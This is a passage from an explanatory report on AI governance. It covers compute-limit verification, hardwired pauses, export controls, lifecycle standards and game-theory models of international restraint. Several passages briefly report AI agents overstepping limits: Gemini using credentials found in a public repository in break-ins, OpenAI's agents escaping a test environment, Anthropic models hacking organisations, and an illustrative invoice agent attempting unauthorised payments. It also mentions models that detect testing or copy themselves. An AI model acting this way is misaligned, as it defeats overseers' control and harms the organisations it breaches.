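Inspectors would then visit the registered data centres, install tamper-proof cameras and measure how much power the chips use. Some proposals also allow short-notice inspections of undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans, seven of which rely on inspectors on site. Military data centres are a problem because few governments would want a rival's inspectors inside them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite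 deep distrust.

Once inside, inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use (inference). During first-stage training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the same model. A chip that answers customers needs to communicate only with the few others that hold its copy of the model. Inspectors could therefore measure or limit the traffic between chips. They could also pick a job from the data centre's records, run it again and check whether the results match. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because, like ordinary use, it consists mostly of generating text.

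A government that pauses only its own companies has a simpler option. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring them to spend all their compute on inference, which a regulator could check by comparing their inference compute with what they sell to customers.

Whistleblowers are most useful where physical checks are weakest, because engineers at a hidden site know it exists. Five of the eight plans would protect whistleblowers. But a small site employs few people who could report it, and workers in a dictatorship take a much greater risk by reporting a site.

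Finally, other countries need a way to respond to a breach. Inspectors could cut the power at a monitored site. If a government refuses to cooperate, the options range from sanctions to destroying the infrastructure, according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Barnett, who also works there, thinks leaders who were worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce a ban on others. That is plausible, but bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre could cause a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent.

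### How long a cheater would need

All of this gets much harder as the limit on training gets lower. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples. Then:

days needed = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

| Chips | A run of 10^24 FLOP | A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
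| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |

If the law forbids only the larger run, a cheater who keeps the site too small for satellites to spot reliably needs about four years to complete it. That gives inspectors, spies and whistleblowers a good chance of finding the site first. If the law forbids the smaller run, a cheater can complete it in a month with a tenth as many chips, in a building that looks like a warehouse.

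The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* proposes setting the limit by how long a skilled team would need to reach a dangerous capability if it started to cheat. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Suppose other countries also need a year to detect a breach and agree on a response. Finishing a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 40,000 chips, so inspectors could miss a few thousand without making the run possible. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, 80 chips are enough.

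### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The pause might last ten years.

An inference-only chip could run a finished model efficiently but would be of little use for training, because it would restrict the operations needed to calculate corrections to the model. These corrections take up about four of the six operations per parameter in the first stage of training. Manufacturers could also design the chip to run only models that have passed a safety standard. In the most extreme version, a single approved model's weights are built into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want them because better models are soon released. A pause would remove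 that drawback, though the chip's owner still could not retrain the model if someone found a dangerous flaw in it.

Until enough of the new chips were available, governments would register the old ones and check that nobody was training with them. They would then phase out the old chips, perhaps keeping some at internationally supervised sites for open research. A thief or smuggler who obtained an inference-only chip still could not train with it, which is a big advantage over a legal limit alone. People could also keep using existing AI, so they would give up much less during a long pause.

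In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of the old chips. At 99.9%, about 20,000 chips would be missing. One cheater who held them all would need nearly two years for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so 99.9% is good enough to enforce a pause at the frontier. It is also far better than anyone has managed so far, since Epoch has traced only 78% of the chips to an owner. Three of Krueger's coauthors, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, concede in Mint that the pause might not last without a thorough enough census.

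Reinforcement learning could create a loophole. In the earlier example, generating attempts took 20 of the 26 operations for each token kept, and an inference-only chip can do that part. A cheater could generate attempts on a large legal stock of new chips and do the rest on a small hidden stock of old ones. Restricting the new chips to approved models would mostly close this loophole, because each round of training changes the cheater's model and the changed version is not approved. The plan therefore depends heavily on that restriction, which hackers working for governments would try to break.

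The pause would also get weaker as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, after five years 1,000 chips could match the 5 × 10^26 run in two months. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but approved models could still help them look for better methods. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves. They also warn that the companies with approved models might become privileged monopolists.

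### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's governance researchers want a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the cap Miotti proposed in 2023, and caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting them. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, would have to move them to a registered facility that inspectors monitor.

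The number 16 is so small because of the limit on training. Sixteen chips of this kind need about five years to do 10^24 operations, whereas 1,000 need a month. A cheater could still link 100 unregistered groups of 16 over the internet and finish in 18 days if the slow connections didn't delay training. In practice they would delay it considerably, though large companies and small groups keep publishing ways to reduce the slowdown. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he admits that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

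The draft also restricts research that would make powerful models cheaper to train or easier to train on scattered chips. Barnett thinks any restraint that lasts more than a few months would need such restrictions. Monitors would track leading researchers and interview them regularly. He argues that few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would attract attention. These research controls are the most intrusive part of the plan because inspectors would have to judge what scientists may think about. Tracking researchers also fails if AI systems can do the research themselves.

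Where inspectors cannot establish what a chip is doing, the owner would have to switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This makes the rule enforceable at known sites, but the AI services those chips provide would be lost. The draft leaves a wider safety margin than the hardwired pause only if governments can find small groups of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this is the first thing governments would fail to do.

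### What export controls have shown

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of the chips and the equipment for making them. The Biden administration closed loopholes every year and negotiated similar controls with Japan and the Netherlands, according to the blog AI Central. In January 2025 it published a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration scrapped that system in May and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

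By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba half that number. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of the approved chips by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy could let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If 880,000 chips matched the ones in the example and worked together, they could do 5 × 10^26 operations in about 16 days. The government therefore approved sales on a scale that smugglers would find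 very hard to match.

Enforcement against suspected smugglers was slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to the *New York Times*, they continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them, on 23 November 2026. That was about a year after the case moved to the Justice Department, and in a year 40,000 hidden chips could complete the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

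Chinese developers also used restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November. A register of chip locations would not have detected them, since every chip was where its owner said it was. Inspectors would have to know who was using the chips and for what.

These failures do not show that a joint pause would fail, because China never agreed to the controls and had reason to evade them. Under a treaty, both governments would look for violations. But a pause would need both governments to stay committed, while the controls needed only the United States, which changed course within three years. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. The controls on chipmaking machines have a better record, since China still cannot make the most advanced machines.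 That supports plans that focus on a few factories more than plans that depend on tracking millions of chips after they are sold.

### What inspectors could do today

| Task | Available now | Not yet available |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor chip production | Inspectors at a few factories | Nothing essential |
| Find existing chips | Sales and tax records, satellites for large sites | A reliable way to find small hidden sites |
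| Confirm a chip's location | Visits to the site | Trackers that owners cannot disable |
| Check what chips are doing | Inspectors with full access, or switching chips off | Automatic checks that protect secrets and resist hacking by governments |
| Make chips enforce a limit | Crude measures such as cutting the power | Inference-only chips in large numbers |
| Confirm that a developer has deleted a model | Nothing reliable | Any proven method |

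Researchers have worked on the missing hardware for years. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed adding devices to AI chips that could prove compliance without revealing what the owner was working on. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers cannot yet build. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to speed up this work now, although they are not sure slowing AI down would be worth it.

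AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that enforcement does not have to wait for better chips. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the frontier companies and read their internal messages and work logs, an arrangement it calls Whole-Lab Inspection. This would probably catch a known company conducting a large forbidden training run, since hundreds of employees would have to keep it out of everything they wrote. But it would expose each country's most valuable trade secrets to its main rival, and it would not find an undeclared laboratory. Better chips would mainly make inspection less intrusive and therefore easier for governments to accept.

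### How the chance to stop could disappear

Barnett examines what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they wanted to. He considers one such development, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, almost impossible to reverse. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights may take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and the developer makes many copies during training. Since nobody can prove that every copy is gone, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips indefinitely. If the weights leaked, this monitoring might not be enough. A RAND report he cites considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses to stop a model that could copy itself from server to server, but Barnett doubts that even these measures would work.

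He also rates more efficient training as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers cannot unlearn a method. The highest estimate he cites is that the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year. Chips that have spread to many small owners would be difficult but not impossible to collect. Political obstacles such as company lobbying or a refusal to admit inspectors can change with the next government.

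Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can see these points of no return in advance. A weakness of that reasoning is that it would justify acting early at any time, however remote the danger, so the burden each measure imposes matters a great deal. Registering chips, keeping chipmaking machines out of countries that would refuse inspection, and funding research on monitoring are small burdens compared with a pause, and a government that never wanted a pause could still use them against smugglers. Barnett's proposal to restrict small buyers from purchasing AI chips directly, and have them rent computing power online instead, is more burdensome. It would keep chips where inspectors could find them, but it would also make universities and start-ups depend on a few large cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves.

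## International standards for the whole life of an AI system

A company that follows international standards writes down how it builds, tests, runs and retires its AI systems, keeps to those procedures, and may pay an outsider to check. The standards are voluntary by default. They are much less intrusive than a ban, which inspectors can enforce only by finding out what other people's chips are doing.

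A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on one way of doing something, so that strangers can rely on the result. A crane in Rotterdam can lift a container from Shanghai because the makers of both followed the same standard for corner fittings. Most AI standards describe how an organisation should work, which is much harder to measure than the dimensions in a container standard.

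### Who writes them

ISO has one member body per country, such as the British Standards Institution. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works the same way for electrical technology. In 2017 the two set up a joint committee on AI, called SC 42. The American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit, runs its secretariat, and China hosted its first meeting. Around 40 countries can vote on the committee.

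The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individuals or companies, rather than countries, vote. Its 2021 standard, IEEE 7000, describes how engineers can deal with ethical concerns while designing a system.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts to ISO and IEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists members from 34 countries, including seven outside the EU. British and Turkish delegates can therefore vote on documents that support the Act, although their governments had no vote on the Act itself.

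### From proposal to publication

A typical ISO/IEC standard goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start, and at least five must offer experts | Up to 3 months |
| Working drafts | A working group writes and revises the text | 6 to 18 months |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the group answers each comment | 2 to 6 months per round |
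| Draft international standard | Passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against | 3 months to vote, then revision |
| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no, with no further technical changes | 2 months |
| Publication | ISO and IEC sell the text | A few weeks |

One example is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 5338. Work began on 19 August 2020, according to ISO/IEC, and the committee had three years to finish. The working group dated its final draft 21 August 2023, two days after the deadline, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 20 December.

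The project therefore took 40 months. It began before ChatGPT existed and ended nine months after GPT-4 was released. If training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, it rises more than 200-fold in that time.

Most members of the working groups work for technology companies or consultancies, and some are academics or officials. National bodies nominate them, but they debate the text as individual experts. Countries take positions mainly when they vote. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues, so a few determined participants can hold up a clause for months. Members' employers usually pay for their time, which consumer groups and small companies can rarely afford to do.

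### What the lifecycle standards require

ISO/IEC 5338 covers the most stages, with processes for defining, controlling, managing, carrying out and improving an AI system from conception to retirement. ISO/IEC based it on two older standards for systems and software, and added processes specific to AI. One of these is continuous validation, which means repeatedly checking that a system in use still works as intended, because its input data can change even if the system does not.

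ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), or ISO/IEC 42001, covers the organisation more than any one product. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routine checks an organisation uses to run an activity. ISO/IEC says the standard suits organisations of any size that provide or use products that contain AI. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible. The organisation then assesses its risks and its effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

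ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is a guide to risk management that adapts ISO's general method to AI. A company identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious it is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, reduces it if it isn't, and keeps watching. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 23894, because the latter contains advice instead of requirements.

None of the three specifies how safe a system has to be. A company that tolerates a lot of risk can follow all of them, as long as it records its reasons and obeys the law.

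### One risk, from design to retirement

Suppose a software company builds an agent to handle invoices. The agent may read them and draft payments, but only a person may send the money. The company worries that the agent will exceed its permissions, for example by using an employee's password to send a payment itself.

In the design stage, the team follows ISO/IEC 23894 to work out how this could happen and what it would cost. It decides to enforce the limit outside the model by having the payment server reject any transfer from the agent's account. It also stores employees' passwords where the agent can't read them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company makes one manager responsible for this risk.

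During training, the team checks which behaviour it rewards. If it rewards the agent for every invoice paid, the agent may learn to get around obstacles, so the team penalises unauthorised attempts and records the change. A company that rents its model from a frontier developer cannot see most of the training. ISO/IEC 42001 covers relations with suppliers, but a small customer has little power to make the developer answer its questions.

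Testing has two parts. Verification checks that the company built what it specified, so testers confirm that the server rejects transfers. Validation checks that the system is fit for its intended use, so testers give the agent 10,000 realistic tasks, some of which it cannot finish without exceeding its permissions. The agent tries to send money in four of them, and the server blocks all four attempts. The standards set no limit on how many such attempts are acceptable. The company sets its own limit, and an auditor checks that it did so and stayed within it.

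Before release, the manager signs a record of the remaining risk, and the company prepares a way to return to an earlier version. The company also tells customers which permissions to give the agent, because a customer who gives it a senior accountant's login would undo the whole design.

Once the agent is in use, the company logs every blocked attempt. Three months later, the frontier developer updates the underlying model, and blocked attempts rise from 4 to 30 per 10,000 tasks. Continuous validation is meant to catch this kind of change. The company goes back to the old model, looks for the cause and adds the new cases to its tests.

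When a company retires an agent, it cancels the agent's accounts and access keys, keeps the logs it might need in court, and checks that no other software depends on the agent. Companies easily neglect this stage. In two of its break-ins in May 2026, Google's Gemini used credentials it had found in a public repository. A retired agent's key would also have worked if it had not been cancelled.

These steps would prevent a lot of ordinary carelessness. They would have helped less against the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. A lifecycle standard would have required OpenAI to write down why it believed its test environment was closed. It would also have required a correction, but only after the break-in.

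### How a voluntary document gains force

Certification is the simplest way to check that a company follows a standard. An outside firm audits the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and, if it passes, issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. In 2025, ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on the competence of these certifiers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models hacked three organisations during misconfigured tests. The hacks are consistent with the certificate, which showed that Anthropic had a system for managing risks but didn't guarantee that the system would catch every one.

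Customers such as hospitals and ministries can require a certificate in their tenders, so suppliers must get one to win the contract. Since 1996, US law has required federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, including in their purchasing. Governments and banks have some power over frontier developers because they are valuable customers, but they have less influence over models that a developer uses only internally.

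Insurers can do the same. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods in the United States, began in 1894 with money from fire insurers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a standard for AI agents in 2025 and links it to audits and insurance. It is too early to know whether certified companies have fewer accidents, so any discount insurers give them is partly a guess.

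A standard can also acquire legal weight even if it is voluntary. If the hospital in the earlier liability example sued, its lawyers could use a published standard as evidence of what a careful developer does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer that promises in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and then ignores it can face a fine.

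World trade law applies to governments instead of companies. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country that regulates a product must base its technical rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. For example, the European Union had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard let Peru sell its own fish as "Peruvian sardines". The EU lost a case under the agreement in 2002 and changed its law.

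The rule is weaker for AI than this case suggests. The agreement covers goods, so it applies to a medical scanner that contains AI but perhaps not to an online chatbot, which looks more like a service. A government worried about catastrophic risk could also argue that a standard without safety limits is inappropriate for reducing that risk. In addition, the WTO's appeals body has not had enough judges to hear cases since December 2019. The rule will therefore discourage needless differences between countries, but it is unlikely to stop a government that wants stricter rules for frontier models.

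### Presumption of conformity

Europe's method is the strongest of these. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act borrows from European product-safety law. The Act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and engineers fill in the details through harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request.

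When a company follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system complies with the EU's AI Act, as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). This presumption of conformity begins only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

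Companies can ignore the standards and rely on their own reading of the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. Few will want to, because they would have to persuade the authorities that their own method was good enough. Providers of some biometric systems would also have to pay an outside assessor where they could otherwise have checked their systems themselves. The standards are therefore close to compulsory in practice, although no parliament voted on their text.

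### Europe's late standards

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards in ten areas by April 2025. They missed that deadline for all the main standards. The first to take effect was EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
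| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes out for public comment |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The EU's amending law, the Omnibus, takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties would have begun under the original Act |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains its presumption of conformity |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing |
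| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI safety components in regulated products |

The Omnibus postponed the first group of duties by 16 months and the second by a year, six days before the first group was due to begin. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the aim was to allow time for the standards and other support to become available. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply for ten weeks before the first standard took legal effect on 14 October, the date given by Digital Policy Alert (2026).

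The committee was only partly to blame for the delay. Its members started work while politicians were still negotiating the AI Act, so the requirements could change while they worked. The blog adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the number of people who had to agree, and requirements that no existing international work covered. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, also mentions that member states were late in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems.

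Europe drafted its own standard, EN 18286, instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, partly because the two documents have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas the draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the AI Act and requires companies to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft includes a table of correspondences between the two, so a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its work. A separate standard fits European law more closely but loses some of the benefit of a single world standard.

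In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards by asking for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern was reasonable, since critics who lose the chance to change a text before it takes effect may wait years for the next version, but the alternative was to delay the protections further.

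When a law depends on standards that do not exist yet, legislators can start the duties anyway, leaving companies to guess what the law means, or delay them until the standards are ready. The AI Act also allowed the Commission to write its own common specifications if the standards were late, but the EU chose to wait.

The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which rely on the Code of Practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code in about ten months. They consulted hundreds of participants, but there were no national votes. Europe therefore wrote detailed expectations for frontier developers quickly, but outside the standards system.

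### The case for this route

Standards give engineers and officials in different countries the same vocabulary. Without it, two regulators comparing incident reports may find that one counts a blocked attempt as an incident and the other doesn't. The draft of EN 18286 takes many of its definitions from ISO and IEC, including its definition of the lifecycle.

International standards also lower the cost of trade. Suppose a company sells its invoice agent in 20 countries, and a full set of safety documents costs $200,000. If each country wants a different set, the company pays $4 million. If they all accept the same set with $10,000 of changes per country, it pays $400,000. Small companies gain the most, because a large one can afford the $4 million.

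Lifecycle standards cover stages that most AI laws neglect, especially when one model replaces another or is retired. Under the draft of EN 18286, a company also puts a system into service when it uses the system for its own purposes, so a bank that builds its own hiring tool is covered even if it never sells the tool. A frontier developer's use of a model to build the next one is not covered, because AI research is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

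Another attraction of international standards is that rival countries already cooperate on them. American and Chinese experts work on the same texts in SC 42, and the two governments can agree on how to describe a test without trusting each other. A later treaty could refer to those texts. But governments tolerate this cooperation partly because it commits them to little, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits on their most capable models.

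### Who has influence, and who can read the text

A standard written without the companies would probably be unworkable, but the companies have money at stake. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of JTC 21's experts. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned how the Commission handled questions about the committee's transparency and the mix of its members. CEN and CENELEC reply that no European work on AI standards has ever had wider participation, and the consumer organisation ANEC helped to write EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

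The public has trouble following how these standards are written. According to a post on the AI Standards Hub, a British website, anyone who wanted a clear picture before the first drafts went out for comment needed access to committee meetings or had to piece it together from minutes. Readers usually have to buy the finished standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest can require free access to them. Standards used to decide when an AI system is safe enough to use should be at least as accessible.

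### Good paperwork, bad product

A company can get a quality certificate for making a product the same way every time, even if the product is unsafe. For about a decade, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company hid the silicone before visits it knew about in advance, and European rules did not generally require the certifier to test the implants.

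A standard can avoid this by requiring a specific outcome. Bicycle helmet makers, for example, put a weighted head form inside a helmet and drop it onto a steel anvil, and the helmet fails if the impact exceeds a fixed limit. Anyone can repeat the test, and a manufacturer with disorganized paperwork still passes if its helmets work.

Nobody has an equivalent test for the risk of losing control of a frontier model, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Standards are normally published, but publishing this test would also let developers train models on the questions. A standards body could publish the method and leave a regulator to keep the tasks secret and renew them. That would work for testing dangerous knowledge of biology or skill at hacking, but much less well for testing a model's intentions.

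Legislators also have to decide who may update a test. If a law refers to a particular edition of the test, companies must meet that edition, even when it is out of date, until officials change the reference. If the law refers to the newest edition, a private committee can change people's legal duties on its own. The EU reviews each edition before it takes legal effect, which is safer but slower.

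### Standards work on frontier models

The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission has put off starting the general-purpose standards until it sees how the Code of Practice works, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Waiting is sensible while testing methods change every few months, because a standard begun now would appear in 2030 if it took as long as ISO/IEC 5338.

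Work has moved faster on security. In early 2026 ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, published EN 304 223 on the cybersecurity of AI models and systems. The standard covers them from secure design to end of life, including the generative models that frontier developers make. ETSI based it on a code that the British government had published in January 2025, and most of the advice adapted established security practice, so the process took about a year.

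The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is trying to copy the first of those advantages. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as model testing that committees can use as a starting point. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for agents, which includes work on how to verify an agent's identity and permissions. This would help with the invoice agent, because the payment server could check a permission that the model cannot alter.

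The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities. These could become the first draft of a standard for frontier testing, because standards committees often start from what companies already do. But writing the first draft would also let the companies choose what the other participants debate. Regulators would need their own testers in those discussions to notice what the companies had left out.

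## Getting competing countries to keep common rules

Two countries can agree on how to test AI systems and still race each other to build better ones. In a simple model of why this happens, each country either restrains its developers or lets them race. The table gives each country's economic and military benefit, using illustrative numbers.

| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
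| Country A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Country A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

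These numbers leave out the danger that a system built in a hurry harms everyone, including the country that held back. Suppose each country's expected loss is 2 if one country races and 2.8 if both do:

| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| Country A races | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1.8, B gets −1.8 |

If the other country restrains, a country now does best by restraining too (a payoff of 3, against 2 for racing). If the other races, racing is still slightly better (−1.8, against −2 for restraining), because a country that restrained alone would still face most of the danger and would also fall behind.

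### Trust and verification

With the shared loss, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so it has to guess. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, then:

expected result of restraining = 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

expected result of racing = 2p − 1.8(1 − p) = 3.8p − 1.8

Restraint is better for A if p is above 1/6, or about 17%. That threshold is low, but it depends on how dangerous A's government thinks the race is. If the losses were 1.2 and 2, A would have to be more than 50% sure that B would restrain itself. If the loss from one country racing were below 1, racing would be better for A even if B were certain to restrain itself.

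Scientists may therefore help an agreement as much as inspectors do, but only if they convince both governments that the danger is real. If American leaders think the loss is small and race, China does better by racing too, even if its leaders accept the higher estimates of 2 and 2.8. A government would hold back while the other raced only if it thought joining the race would add more than 1 to the loss.

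Inspections can help even if both governments ignore the danger. With the original numbers, if inspectors catch a cheater early with probability q and both countries then race, the cheater can expect 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. If q is above 1/3, this is less than the 3 it would get by complying, so inspectors can miss many violations and still deter cheating. But this assumes the other country can catch up as soon as it learns of the breach. If the leaders are only months apart, a breach that takes a year to confirm may already have decided the race.

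The model also treats the two countries as equals. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A joint pause would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want something in return. The model leaves out third countries, and companies that race against their government's wishes, and it lets each country choose only once. Real governments can limit their developers a little at a time and lift the limits if the other side cheats, which makes cooperation easier than it looks in the tables.

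### How many countries each route needs

The more a rule slows developers down, the harder it is for one country to adopt alone. Publishing a safety policy takes almost no time, so California could require it without waiting for other governments. But a country that forbids a training run could lose its lead.

| Route | One country alone | The United States and China | Nearly every country |
|---|---|---|---|
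| No new regulation | Enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Disclosure and audits | Enough for developers it can reach | Needed to cover most frontier developers | Not needed |
| Approval | Enough for releases in its own market, or for training delays shorter than its lead | Needed for longer training delays | Needed once small developers can train dangerous models |
| Ban or pause | Enough only for a short pause | Needed for a long one | Needed if the compute limit is low |
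| International standards | Enough to improve its own companies' practice | Useful for shared definitions | Needed for the full savings in trade |

As training gets cheaper, more rules will work only if nearly every country adopts them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At $2 an hour per chip, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $700 million. At that rate of decline, a developer could match the result four years later for about $7 million, which companies in dozens of countries could afford. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore be enough for several years, but other countries would have to join during that time.

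### Four possible institutions

Ho, Barnhart and their co-authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe four institutions that countries could set up. Each would change a different part of the race to develop advanced AI.

A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It could bring governments' estimates of the shared loss closer together. But there is much less research on the risks of advanced AI than on the climate, where one recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Governments might also pressure the experts they nominate.

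An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. Checking would give each country a reason to trust the others. Ho and colleagues warn that international bodies set standards slowly, that countries may not join, and that last year's frontier models are already widely available.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it, as Gavi does with vaccines. A country that restrained its own developers would then fall less far behind, and the Collaborative could give access only to countries that accept common rules. But sharing a general-purpose model also makes its dangerous uses available.

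An AI Safety Project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. If it succeeded, it would reduce the shared loss. But if the loss from one country racing fell from 2 to 0.8, a country that raced alone would get 3.2, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. Safer technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, though it is still worth having.

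### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met a minimum standard. National regulators would still inspect the companies, so no foreign inspector would need to see a developer's secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to do the inspections.

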